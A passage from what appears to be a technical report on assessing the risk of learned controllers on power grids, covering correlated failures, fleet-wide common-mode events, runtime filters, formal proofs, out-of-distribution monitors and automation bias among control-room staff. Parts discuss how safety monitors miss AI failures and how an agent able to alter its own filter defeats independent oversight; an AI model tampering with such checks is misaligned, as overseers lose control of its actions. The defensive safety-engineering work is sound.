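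Changing the learning method alone did not make errors independent either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues that combined different types of conventional classifier on network-intrusion and hospital-readmission data. Joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if the classifiers failed independently.

For the grid operator, these results favour a second controller trained in a separately built simulator, or on records from another source, over one that differs only in its random seed. They don't give a beta factor, because none of the experiments involved controllers.

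### How far the results apply to grid controllers

The language-model results apply most directly if both vendors adapt the same large pretrained model. Otherwise, the overlap in failures could be smaller, because two grid controllers might have no training data in common, whereas language models learn from much of the same public text. It could also be larger, because controllers for one region face the same network and may have learned from the same few storms. The tasks differ too, since an overload may have several good remedies while a multiple-choice question has one right answer.

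The failure rates are also very different. Bhardwaj and colleagues' agents failed on more than a third of tasks. Two agents cannot fail together more often than either fails alone, so the joint failure probability can be at most 2.7 times the independent figure when each fails 37% of the time, but up to 1,000 times that figure when each fails 1 time in 1,000. Applying McDonnell and colleagues' factor of 3.53 to the grid controllers would give a joint failure probability of 3.5 in a million, which is far too low for most of the cases considered so far.

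### Measuring the overlap between two controllers

The grid operator can measure the overlap for its own candidates:

1. Draw overloads from the operational profile, leaving out any that either developer used for training or tuning.
2. Run each controller separately on every overload, from the same starting state and with the same equipment faults. Give each one the measurements it would receive in service, including errors from any shared source.
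3. Apply the definition of failure to every run, and count the overloads on which both controllers fail, only one fails or neither does.
4. Divide the number of joint failures by the number of failures of one controller, and calculate an interval for the result.

Suppose the operator runs 100,000 simulated overloads:

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
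| A succeeds | 70 | 99,830 | 99,900 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

When A fails, B also fails 30% of the time, with a 95% interval from 21% to 40%. The probability that both fail is 0.0003, with an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00043, which is 300 times what it would be if they failed independently. With the staff as a further safeguard, that interval corresponds to one uncontrolled outage every 230 to 490 years, assuming this sampling error is the only source of uncertainty.

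The odds ratio in this table is about 611, not far below the 784 for agents sharing a model. Yet B fails in 30% of the cases where A fails, compared with 92% for the second agent when the two shared a model. Odds ratios help researchers compare pairs with different failure rates, but the PRA needs the joint failure probability. If one controller fails more often than the other, the assessor should also report the conditional probability in both directions. With the smaller model from the same vendor, the second agent failed in 97% of the cases where the first failed, but the first failed in 75% of the cases where the second failed.

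If A's 100 failures come from only 12 storms, the interval from 21% to 40% is too narrow. The assessor can instead draw 12 storms at random from those 12, allowing repeats, recalculate the percentage, and repeat this process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a more realistic interval, though 12 storms is still a small sample.

The operator can compare B with a copy of A retrained from a different random seed. If the copy fails in 32% of the cases where A fails and B fails in 30%, the second vendor has added almost no diversity. If the operator tests several candidates and chooses the one with the fewest joint failures, that count will probably be low partly by luck, so the estimate for the risk assessment should come from a fresh set of overloads.

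## One controller at many sites

A vendor with a working controller will want to sell it to many sites. If copies run at many sites on the same grid, one disturbance can make several of them fail at once. The assessor therefore needs to know how many sites will fail together and how much power the grid will lose, as well as the overlap between two controllers.

### The same average, much larger accidents

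Suppose 100 battery plants each supply 250 megawatts (MW) to one grid. At each plant, a learned controller keeps the batteries supplying power through disturbances, such as the brief dip in voltage when lightning strikes a line. The grid has 100 disturbances a year, and each one affects every plant. Each controller fails in one disturbance out of 1,000, and its plant then disconnects. The average is 0.1 plant failures per disturbance, or ten a year, whether or not the failures are related.

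If the failures are independent, the probability that exactly k plants fail in one disturbance is

P(k fail) = C(100, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants out of 100. Adding up the terms from k = 5 to k = 100 gives about 7 in 100 million. At 100 disturbances a year, five or more plants would fail together about once in 140,000 years.

Now suppose, as with the overloads earlier, that 1% of disturbances are hard, and that each controller fails on 10% of those, independently of the others, and on none of the rest. Each controller still fails once in 1,000 disturbances, but a hard disturbance disconnects ten plants on average, and at least five 98% of the time. Five or more plants therefore fail together in about 1 in 100 disturbances, or about once a year.

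Any two of these plants have an effective beta factor of 0.1, but that figure does not determine how large the accidents are. The table compares four fleets with the same average number of failures:

| How the failures are related | At least 5 plants fail | At least 20 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 in 100 million | Practically never | Practically never |
| 1% of disturbances are hard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | Practically never |
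| A tenth of each plant's failures come from a cause that reaches every plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All failures come from such a cause | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two middle fleets both have a beta factor of 0.1. One loses about ten plants once a year, and the other loses all 100 once a century. An assessor who has only compared controllers in pairs cannot tell these fleets apart. To distinguish them, engineers have to simulate each disturbance at all the plants at once, with the measurements each plant would receive, and record the total megawatts lost.

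Evidence of a fleet's reliability also accumulates more slowly than the fleet's size suggests. After 30 disturbances, the vendor could cite 3,000 demands without a failure, which would support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if the demands were independent. But if all the controllers failed together on 1% of disturbances, ten times the claimed rate, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no failures in those 30 disturbances.

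Separate risk assessments for the 100 plants could correctly estimate one failure per plant every ten years, or ten a year in total, but they would not show that the ten might happen on the same morning. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi made the same kind of mistake by assessing each reactor separately.

### What a grid can lose at once

Grid operators plan for their systems to survive the sudden loss of any one large element, such as the biggest generating unit or a major line. This rule, called the N-1 criterion, also determines how much spare capacity they keep ready. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) explains that each organisation responsible for balancing supply and demand holds enough reserve to cover its "most severe single contingency".

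Suppose the largest unit on the battery plants' grid supplies 1,200 MW and the reserve is sized to cover its loss. Each battery plant supplies 250 MW, so the reserve covers the loss of four plants (1,000 MW) but not five (1,250 MW). A mistake in the model that all the plants run can therefore remove more power than the failure of any machine on the grid, even though no single plant is large enough to worry the planners.

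When supply drops suddenly, the grid's frequency falls below its normal value (60 hertz in North America). Other generators respond automatically and stop the fall within seconds. The frequency settles a little below normal, and the operator then uses the reserve to bring it back. If the loss is much larger than the grid was designed for, the frequency may keep falling until automatic relays disconnect customers to bring demand back in line with supply.

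A cascade can start because generators also disconnect to avoid damage. NERC's rules in 2016 allowed generators in the western grid to disconnect after 30 seconds at 58.4 hertz, and immediately at 57. Each disconnection worsens the shortage and lowers the frequency further, which may disconnect more generators. Replacement power also reaches customers by different routes and may overload the lines along the way. The controller in the grid example would then have to handle several overloads at once, probably in a combination missing from its training data.

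A sudden loss of demand causes the opposite problem. Generators briefly produce more power than customers use, so frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines.

### Solar plants that disconnected together

Events of this kind have already happened with conventional controllers that were not learned. The controllers in the following cases followed fixed settings that engineers had chosen, and shared settings were enough to make them act together.

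On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused 15 faults on transmission lines. Protective equipment cleared the most damaging of them in about 42 milliseconds, but solar plants across the region cut their output by 1,178 MW. The fault had not disconnected any of them. They had inverters, the electronic devices that convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, and the inverters reacted to the disturbance in two main ways:

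- About 700 MW disconnected because inverters misread the frequency. The fault had distorted the voltage, and for an instant the inverters measured less than 57 hertz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867.
- About 450 MW stopped because the voltage fell below 90% of normal, the level at which most installed inverters paused their output.

NERC's investigators replayed the recorded fault with manufacturers and traced the misreading to one inverter model. It was set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz. Many manufacturers believed that a NERC standard required this, although the standard was meant only to permit disconnection at that frequency. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and 10 inverter manufacturers in the event, so buying from different suppliers had not kept the plants from acting together.

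The size of the loss was hard to predict from the fault. The 15 faults that day were roughly similar in strength and duration, but 11 caused no loss of solar output, three caused losses of between 30 and 311 MW, and one caused the largest loss. Once the local utility and grid operator knew what to look for, they found seven more cases over the next nine months. NERC also simulated a single fault and found that it might pull the voltage below 90% at inverters with a combined output of about 7,200 MW, six times the loss in the fire.

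Texas had a similar event on 9 May 2021, which NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) describes. A surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, and that station lost 192 MW. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW, and wind plants another 36 MW. The causes were more varied than in California:

| Cause of the solar loss | MW |
|---|---|
| Inverters lost synchronism with the grid's voltage | 389 |
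| Inverters disconnected on high voltage | 269 |
| Inverters paused on low voltage and recovered slowly | 153 |
| Equipment on the plants' internal lines disconnected on high voltage | 147 |
| Inverters or internal equipment disconnected on low frequency | 69 |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 |

One manufacturer's inverters accounted for 63% of the solar loss. A fault tree with a single event called "inverters misread frequency" would have covered only a small part of it.

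Fixing one cause did not always prevent a repeat. On 26 June 2021, two more faults near Odessa reduced solar output by 518 MW and then 179 MW. Two neighbouring plants that had lost 205 MW in May lost 260 MW this time, because a different protective function tripped them. NERC and Texas RE think the manufacturer had probably switched off one of the functions that disconnected its inverters, and another then reacted instead. They report that no corrections were planned at most of the plants affected in May, and that several owners said their plants had operated as designed.

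In 2022 a fault caused a larger loss, which ERCOT (2022) put at 1,709 MW across 14 solar sites. Nine of those sites had also lost output in May 2021. By ERCOT's breakdown, the same manufacturer's inverters again accounted for most of the loss, 1,116 MW compared with 679 MW the year before. The manufacturer had more inverters in service by then, so an uncorrected weakness affected more of the grid.

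### Data centres that left the grid together

Data centres have done the same thing on the demand side. They have batteries and generators to keep their computers running when the power supply falters, and automatic systems control when they switch over.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes most of this to a scheme that counts voltage dips. The scheme typically moves a data centre to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Nobody had checked how the grid engineers'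 normal sequence for restoring the line would interact with the data-centre engineers' cautious rule for protecting computers.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. After a fault on one 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had ever seen (Wharton 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM reports large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. It is now considering standards for how well data centres must stay connected through brief disturbances (Howland 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

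Each data centre in these events did its job, since its computers kept running. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems, argues that no single setting was wrong and that the trouble came from companies copying the same designs from campus to campus. An assessor who defines failure separately for each site would record thousands of successes. A fleet therefore needs its own definition of failure, for example the sites together dropping more megawatts than the grid has in reserve.

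NERC had already issued an alert at its highest level on 4 May 2026, before the July event. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), covers AI data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other computing loads. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it issued the alert because large loads were dropping within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The most relevant of the alert's seven actions is for planners to find credible events in which many computing loads drop together and add them to the list of losses they study. The actions are not mandatory, but grid companies had to report on them by 3 August.

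Planners could list learned controllers in the same way, treating all the sites that run one model as a single element that can fail. They would need to know which sites those are and how the model behaves. NERC's experience with data centres suggests that predicting this behaviour could be difficult. Grid models could not predict the behaviour of 77% of the 33,282 MW of data centres that it evaluated, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

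### A simulation of AI-equipped operators

The research organisation RAND has simulated what happens as more of a grid's participants adopt AI. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) adapted an existing model in which some operators generate power and others buy it for groups of consumers. Each operator chooses how much to produce or consume, seeking the best result for itself, and everyone incurs a penalty if total supply and demand differ. At each step, one randomly selected operator can change its choice, unless a communication failure has cut it off.

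The researchers gave AI-equipped operators one advantage at a time:

- weighing every possible action, when other operators could consider only small changes from their current one
- making decisions more often
- losing communications half as often
- choosing the best available action more reliably

They varied the number of AI-equipped operators from one of each kind to twelve, and ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 steps. They then measured the combined welfare of all the operators.

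Only the ability to weigh every action lowered performance. With few AI-equipped operators, welfare climbed to its highest level and mostly stayed there. As their number grew, more runs fell into a worse state. Operators choose partly at random in this model, so each occasionally makes a poor choice. If the operator is choosing from a narrow range, the error is small and the next operators can make up for it, but an error from the full range may be too large for them to correct.

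Tapia and colleagues identify three conditions for the harm: the AI's actions are unrestricted, a large share of operators use it, and it sometimes makes inefficient decisions. They recommend limiting the range of actions, keeping AI in less critical positions or adding human oversight. In their simulation, however, when they restricted the AI-equipped operators to small changes too, the system became stable but settled at a lower level of welfare than it reached with a few unrestricted operators.

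The researchers describe the work as exploratory. The simulation uses one algorithm in one grid model and does not represent overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also could not fully reproduce the original model's results. The "AI" is the original algorithm rather than a trained model, and the researchers created the less capable operators by narrowing their choices. Only one operator acts at a time, so the operators do not share mistakes. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about AI in real grids and no evidence about correlated failures. It does illustrate why the size of each action matters, because a grid can absorb many small errors more easily than a few large ones.

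### Limiting how much one model controls

A grid operator could cap the capacity under any one model. A cap equal to the 1,200 MW reserve would allow four of the battery plants to share a model, so the 100 plants would need 25 models. The table assumes the worst about copies, that all plants with the same model fail together, and shows how often the grid would lose more than its reserve:

| Models | Plants per model | If the models fail independently | If the same 1% of disturbances are hard for all of them | Average loss in the hard case |
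|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years | 25,000 MW |
| 25 | 4 | Once in 34 years | Once in 1.4 years | 3,200 MW |
| 50 | 2 | Once in 530 years | Once in 1.1 years | 2,700 MW |
| 100 | 1 | Once in 140,000 years | Once a year | 2,500 MW |

The cap makes the largest accidents much smaller in both cases. It makes excessive losses rarer only if the models are vulnerable to different disturbances. If they are all vulnerable to the same ones, dividing the plants among more models replaces one very large loss per decade with a moderate one nearly every year. That may still be better, since losing 25,000 MW at once could black out the whole grid, while load shedding might contain a loss of 3,200 MW. The table also shows that a cap equal to the reserve is too loose, because the loss from two models failing together exceeds the reserve. This happens once in 34 years even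 if the models fail independently.

Diversity also costs money. Testing 25 models to the standard of 1 in 1,000 would take about 75,000 demands without a failure, instead of 2,995 for one model, and engineers would have to repeat much of this work whenever the grid changed. The additional models may also be less reliable than the best one, and if they fail twice as often, the grid loses twice as many plants on average.

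The grid operator could hold more reserve instead. In the fleet where 1% of disturbances are hard and controllers fail independently within them, enough reserve to cover 17 plants (4,250 MW) would reduce excessive losses to about once a century. This is three and a half times the original amount, and keeping it available would cost money all year.

Mixing versions within each region can limit the loss from a shared mistake. A voltage dip is usually strongest near the fault, so if each region has its own version, a dip may reach every site with that version and few others. If 20 battery plants in a region all run one version, a shared mistake removes 5,000 MW. With five versions spread evenly among them, a mistake in one removes 1,000 MW, which is within the reserve. The Odessa event reached plants 200 miles away, so regions would have to be very large to avoid this problem. Using one version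 per region is more convenient, however, because engineers can train it on local conditions and control-room staff have only one kind of behaviour to learn.

Updates need their own limit, because a faulty version can otherwise reach the whole fleet in one night. In a staged rollout, the vendor installs the new version at a few sites and waits before updating the rest. Starting with four battery plants would keep the possible loss within the reserve. The wait also provides limited evidence about the new version. Over three months, or about 25 disturbances, a version that fails on half of them would almost certainly fail at least once, while one that fails on 1 in 100 would have only a 22% chance of doing so. If the update corrects a dangerous fault, the remaining sites keep running the faulty version during the wait.

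All these limits are cheaper to set before the equipment is installed. After the Blue Cut Fire, at least one manufacturer told NERC that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement before they could keep supplying current through a voltage dip, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. Learned controllers are easier to change if the vendor can send new software over a network, but the vendor must then make sure that nobody can send an update to every site at once.

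## How much protection to credit to filters, monitors and operators

In the grid example, control-room staff have so far been the only safeguard against an outage when the controller fails. The grid operator could add a filter that checks each command before release, a mathematical proof that limits what the controller can command, or a monitor that rejects inputs unlike the training data. For each safeguard, the event tree needs the probability that it fails *given that the controller has just failed*. The safeguard's average failure probability is easier to measure but can be far lower.

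### Why the average is misleading

Suppose engineers test a filter meant to block wrong commands. They draw overloads from the operational profile, invent a wrong command for each, and count how many the filter misses. The table puts the results beside the controller's failure fractions from the earlier tests:

| Situation | Share of overloads | Controller fails | Filter misses a wrong command |
|---|---|---|---|
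| All other lines in service | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| One other line out of service | 9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Storm, with several lines out | 1% | 2% | 40% |

On average the filter misses (0.90 × 0.01) + (0.09 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 0.40) = 0.0175 of wrong commands. But the controller never failed with all other lines in service, and more than half of its failures in service would happen in storms. When it does fail, the filter misses

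[(0.09 × 0.002 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 0.02 × 0.40)] / 0.00038 = 0.23

This is 13 times the average, for the same reason as with two controllers that tend to fail on the same overloads. The calculation also assumes that, within each situation, the filter's misses are independent of the controller's mistakes. Shared causes would raise the figure.

Improving a controller can increase the share of its failures that a monitor misses. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm placing a cube in a tray, while an AI model judged from a camera image whether each attempt had succeeded. Training the controller raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, and attempts that ended with the arm still holding the cube above the tray floor fell from 15.9% to 1.8%. But the judge passed 50.0% of these failures as successes, compared with 31.1% without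 the training. The judge and camera were the same in both cases.

After training, a larger share of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the rim could hide the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with it above. The main comparison covers one task and one camera view, with only 175 such failures left after training. Undetected failures still fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, so training made the system safer, though by less than the ninefold drop in these failures would suggest. A grid operator should measure a filter's miss rate again after the vendor improves the controller.

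### Checking each command before release

A runtime filter for the grid controller would work in four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The filter applies the command to a computer model of the grid in its present state and calculates the flow on every line.
3. If all flows are within limits, the filter releases the command.
4. If not, it blocks the command and substitutes no action, a safer command or one from a fallback controller.

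Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a filter in Grid2Op. It simulates one step ahead, vetoes any action predicted to load a line above 98% of its rating, and does nothing instead. Malik combined it with a plain learned controller and with a two-level one, in which a learned policy picks broad goals and a lower layer carries them out. Both learned on a grid with 14 substations, and each run lasted at most 200 steps:

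| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 30 runs | Plain | 164 | 92% | – |
| | Plain with filter | 188 | 89% | – |
| Forced line outage, 20 runs | Plain | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Plain with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Plain | 200 | 88% | 0 |
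| | Two-level | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two-level with stricter filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The filter tripled the plain controller's survival after an outage, which is good evidence that it stops harmful commands. But lines still reached an average peak of 114% of their rating. If an outage has already overloaded a line, blocking a bad command does not remove the overload. The two-level controller did much better after an outage, but the filter intervened only five times in 20 runs, so the controller probably deserves most of the credit. On the larger grid, the plain controller survived every step without a filter, so we cannot tell from that test whether the filter prevents collapses.

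Twenty runs without a collapse are too few to show that the failure probability is below about 1 in 7 per run. The filter also predicted flows with the simulator's own model of the grid, and Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute.

### Fallback controllers and shared data

Blocking a command does not fix the problem the command was meant to relieve, so a filter needs a fallback controller. This could be a conventional program that reduces the output of generators chosen in advance. Such a program costs more than a learned controller but is easier to check.

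Suppose that in 30 of every 100 failures the learned controller sends no command, and in the other 70 it sends a wrong one. Of the wrong commands, 14 result from bad measurements or an outdated network model that the filter also uses, so it lets all 14 through. It blocks 95% of the other 56, or about 53. If the fallback controller then relieves the line in 80% of those 53 cases, the two safeguards together recover from about 43 of the 100 failures. Their combined failure probability is therefore about 57%, even though the filter blocks 95% of the wrong commands it has the information to recognise.

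A timer would help more than a better filter. If the timer triggers the fallback controller whenever a line has been overloaded for a minute, the fallback also acts in the 30 cases with no command and relieves the overload in 24 of them. The safeguards then fail in 33 of 100 cases. A perfect filter would prevent only about two of those failures, whereas separate measurements and a separately maintained network model could prevent about ten.

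According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508 allows designers to treat a learned component as unrelated to safety only if it is sufficiently independent of the mechanism that monitors it. They must then develop the monitoring mechanism to the level originally required of the component. For the grid operator, the filter, timer and fallback controller would have to meet the target of 1 in 1,000 without any credit for the learned controller, which would serve mainly to reduce costs.

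If a controller were built on a general-purpose AI agent that could change the filter's settings or the data the filter reads, it would be harder to claim that the filter is independent of the controller.

### Proving limits on a neural network's output

Formal verification can calculate bounds on a neural network's output that hold for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested.

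Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The true output never exceeds 1, and the verifier has to prove that it stays below 1.5. Three methods give different results:

- **Interval arithmetic** records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Both neurons can reach 1, so the upper bound is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The method ignores the fact that the two neurons cannot both be large at once.
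- **Linear bounds** put a straight line above each neuron: max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the upper bound is 1.
- **Branch and bound** splits the input range. When x is positive the second neuron is zero, and when x is negative the first is zero, so even interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 on each half.

Larger networks need a combination of these. CROWN, a widely used family of methods, calculates linear bounds and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. Exact methods can always reach an answer in principle, but k neurons that may each be on or off can create up to 2ᵏ cases.

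Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks that estimate the cheapest safe operating point for grids with 57 to 793 buses, or connection points. The networks had three hidden layers of up to 250 neurons. Training penalised the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out. Giraud and colleagues proved that one network's solutions for the 57-bus grid never overload a line. For the 793-bus grid, the penalty reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The worst violation in 5,000 tests was 0.05 times nominal, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Even a violation of 0.05 is serious, since permitted voltages usually stay within 5 to 10% of nominal.

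In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose structure follows the grid's connections. On a 118-bus grid, they proved that 91.5% of predicted voltages stayed within limits when the power inputs varied by 0.1%, and 76.8% when they varied by 1%. The rest were unsafe or undecided. The proofs cover only the predicted voltages, not the real ones, so a network that always predicted a normal voltage would pass every time, however wrong it was.

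*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) reports the largest result, certifying learned controllers on networks of up to 13,659 buses in about 13 minutes. The method uses a barrier certificate, a function that is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe one. If the controller keeps the function below a threshold between the two, the system cannot become unsafe. The method relies on the system being monotone, meaning that raising any state or input never lowers a later state. The verifier can then check the corners of a few regions instead of sampling everywhere.

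Alavi and colleagues used the layout of real test grids but simplified the physics to coupled oscillators. They note that engineers can sometimes design a system to be monotone or represent it within a larger monotone system. The controller in the grid example does not obviously qualify, because rerouting power lowers the flow on some lines and raises it on others.

### Which events a proof removes

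A proof removes the event "the model gives a wrong command" from the fault tree only for the inputs and kinds of error it covers. The tree still includes events for bad measurements, a wrong network model, late commands, a broken link and situations outside the proven range.

Even a limited proof can be valuable for common situations, which are slow to test. When all other lines are in service, for example, the earlier 1,000 clean runs could not rule out a contribution of almost three times the target. A proof that the controller always relieves the line in that situation would cut that contribution to zero, apart from the events just listed.

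Extending the proof to outages is harder. Giraud and colleagues varied only the loads, between 60% and 100% of nominal, and kept the grid's layout fixed. If every layout needed its own proof, a grid with 200 lines would require 200 proofs for single outages and about 1.3 million for triple outages. For the related task of judging whether a power system is stable, *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses proofs for small systems and tests for medium ones because the computation required grows so quickly.

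The proof itself can also be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports results for seven tools on 186 problems based on aircraft collision avoidance. Three tools solved all 186, but one of the seven was penalized for a wrong answer. Running two different verifiers reduces this risk.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of a common neuron function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that results can depend on the order in which a machine adds numbers, and that an attacker could build a network that misbehaves on only one type of machine. The grid operator should therefore test the proven property on the computer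 that will run the controller.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs checks whether the model has to extrapolate. Shorthill and colleagues at INL developed one called DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation) and tested it on a simulated accident in a small experimental reactor, in which one of two coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. A neural network uses the coolant flow and the temperature above the core to estimate the peak temperature inside the fuel, which the plant generally cannot measure. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 10°C of the simulated value.

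DARE treats the two inputs and the estimate as a point in three dimensions and finds the three nearest points in the training data. With one of the settings they tried, a training point at distance d scores

0.2^(d/10)

where d combines the differences in flow (in kilograms per second) and in the two temperatures (in °C). An identical point scores 1, and a point 10 units away scores 0.2. DARE accepts the estimate if the average of the three scores is at least 0.5. If the nearest points are 1, 3 and 5 units away, they score 0.85, 0.62 and 0.45, and the average of 0.64 is high enough. If they are 4, 6 and 8 units away, the average is 0.39 and DARE rejects the estimate.

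Shorthill and colleagues first examined single transients (simulated accidents), then sets of 255 transients with 510,000 estimates in each set. With this setting, DARE accepted no wrong estimates in any of them, but it also rejected many correct ones:

| Test data | Correct estimates rejected, sample transient | Correct estimates rejected, full set |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 9.8% | 10.8% |
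| Hotter | 92.3% | about 60% |
| Colder | – | 46.0% |

For the full hotter set, Shorthill and colleagues report 68.4%, which treats every rejected estimate as correct. Excluding the 108,590 wrong estimates in that set lowers the figure to about 60%. A stricter setting rejected 31.5% of correct estimates in the familiar sample and 98.0% in the hotter one.

The perfect record on wrong estimates is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Successive estimates within a transient are closely related, so each set counts as at most 255 independent tests, which can support a miss rate of about 1 in 85 at best. The record also depends on how DARE is tuned. When Shorthill and colleagues tuned it on the training data to reject as few correct estimates as possible without accepting wrong ones, it accepted about 500 wrong estimates in the familiar test set. They recommend leaving a margin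 instead.

False rejections can also make the system less safe. Suppose the fallback controller fails on 1 in 100 ordinary overloads. If a monitor needlessly sends it 10.8% of overloads, this adds 0.108 × 0.01, or about 0.001, to the overall failure probability, which is as much as the learned controller's whole allowance. Judging by the hotter data, a monitor would probably reject most often in unusual conditions such as a heatwave, when the staff are already busy. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which compares monitors for aircraft landing by camera, reports the same trade-off. Its monitor for unfamiliar images prevented many errors but could also reject images that the model handled well, greatly reducing availability in conditions such as fog.

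DARE can't detect mistakes in the training data itself. If a simulator lets generators respond instantly, the monitor will classify an overload like the simulated ones as familiar and accept a command that comes too late. The method is also harder to set up with more inputs. The reactor model has two, while a grid controller may have thousands.

### Control-room staff

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that people fail at a task. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces its development. Early methods divided a task into steps and assigned each step a probability of error. Later methods adjust for conditions such as training, workload and the quality of written procedures, and the newest also model how people perceive a problem and decide what to do.

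Xiao and colleagues examined 59 events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. Poorly designed screens or controls played a part in 42.6% of them and made the odds of staff departing from procedure 2.35 times as high. Event reports leave out tasks that staff performed correctly, so an assessor can't calculate an error probability from these figures. They do suggest that the assessor should examine what staff will see on their screens when the controller fails.

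Time matters most in the grid example. Suppose the staff have five minutes, and the time they need has a median of three minutes and exceeds five in one case in ten. This gives the failure probability of 0.1 used so far. If the time they need follows a lognormal distribution, an alarm that comes one minute late raises their failure probability to 0.24, and one that comes two minutes late raises it to 0.5. A timer that waits a minute before calling the fallback controller could therefore use up time the staff need, unless it alerts them at the start. If one controller failure in ten leaves the staff no time at all, their failure probability is at least 0.1, however skilled they are.

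Skills also fade without practice. Before automation, the staff relieved 100 overloads a year by hand. Afterwards they have to step in about once every ten years, which is about once in 50 years for each of the five shift teams. A failure probability of 0.1 estimated in the controller's first year may be too low ten years later. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same danger for nuclear safety reviewers but gives no figures for how fast skills decline.

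Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automatic system even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or to follow wrong advice. Stein collects figures from earlier experiments, mostly in medicine. Trainee doctors read heart traces correctly 57% of the time, but only 48% with a system that researchers had made inaccurate. In another experiment, accurate AI advice raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference.

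The size of automation bias depends on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with little stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing their normal work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that it is unsettled whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

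None of these studies measured control-room staff supervising an automatic grid controller, so an assessor can't apply their percentages directly. But the studies do give good reason to doubt a figure based on how well staff manage without automation. Stein also cites evidence that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag, so having a second person in the control room does not justify reducing 0.1 to 0.01.

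The grid operator can measure its own staff's failure rate with unannounced simulator drills. These would use overloads on which the controller really failed and show staff the same faulty measurements they would have seen. If staff fail 3 of 30 drills, the 95% interval for that rate is 2% to 27%. The drills also maintain skills, and Stein reports that training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

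### Credit for several safeguards together

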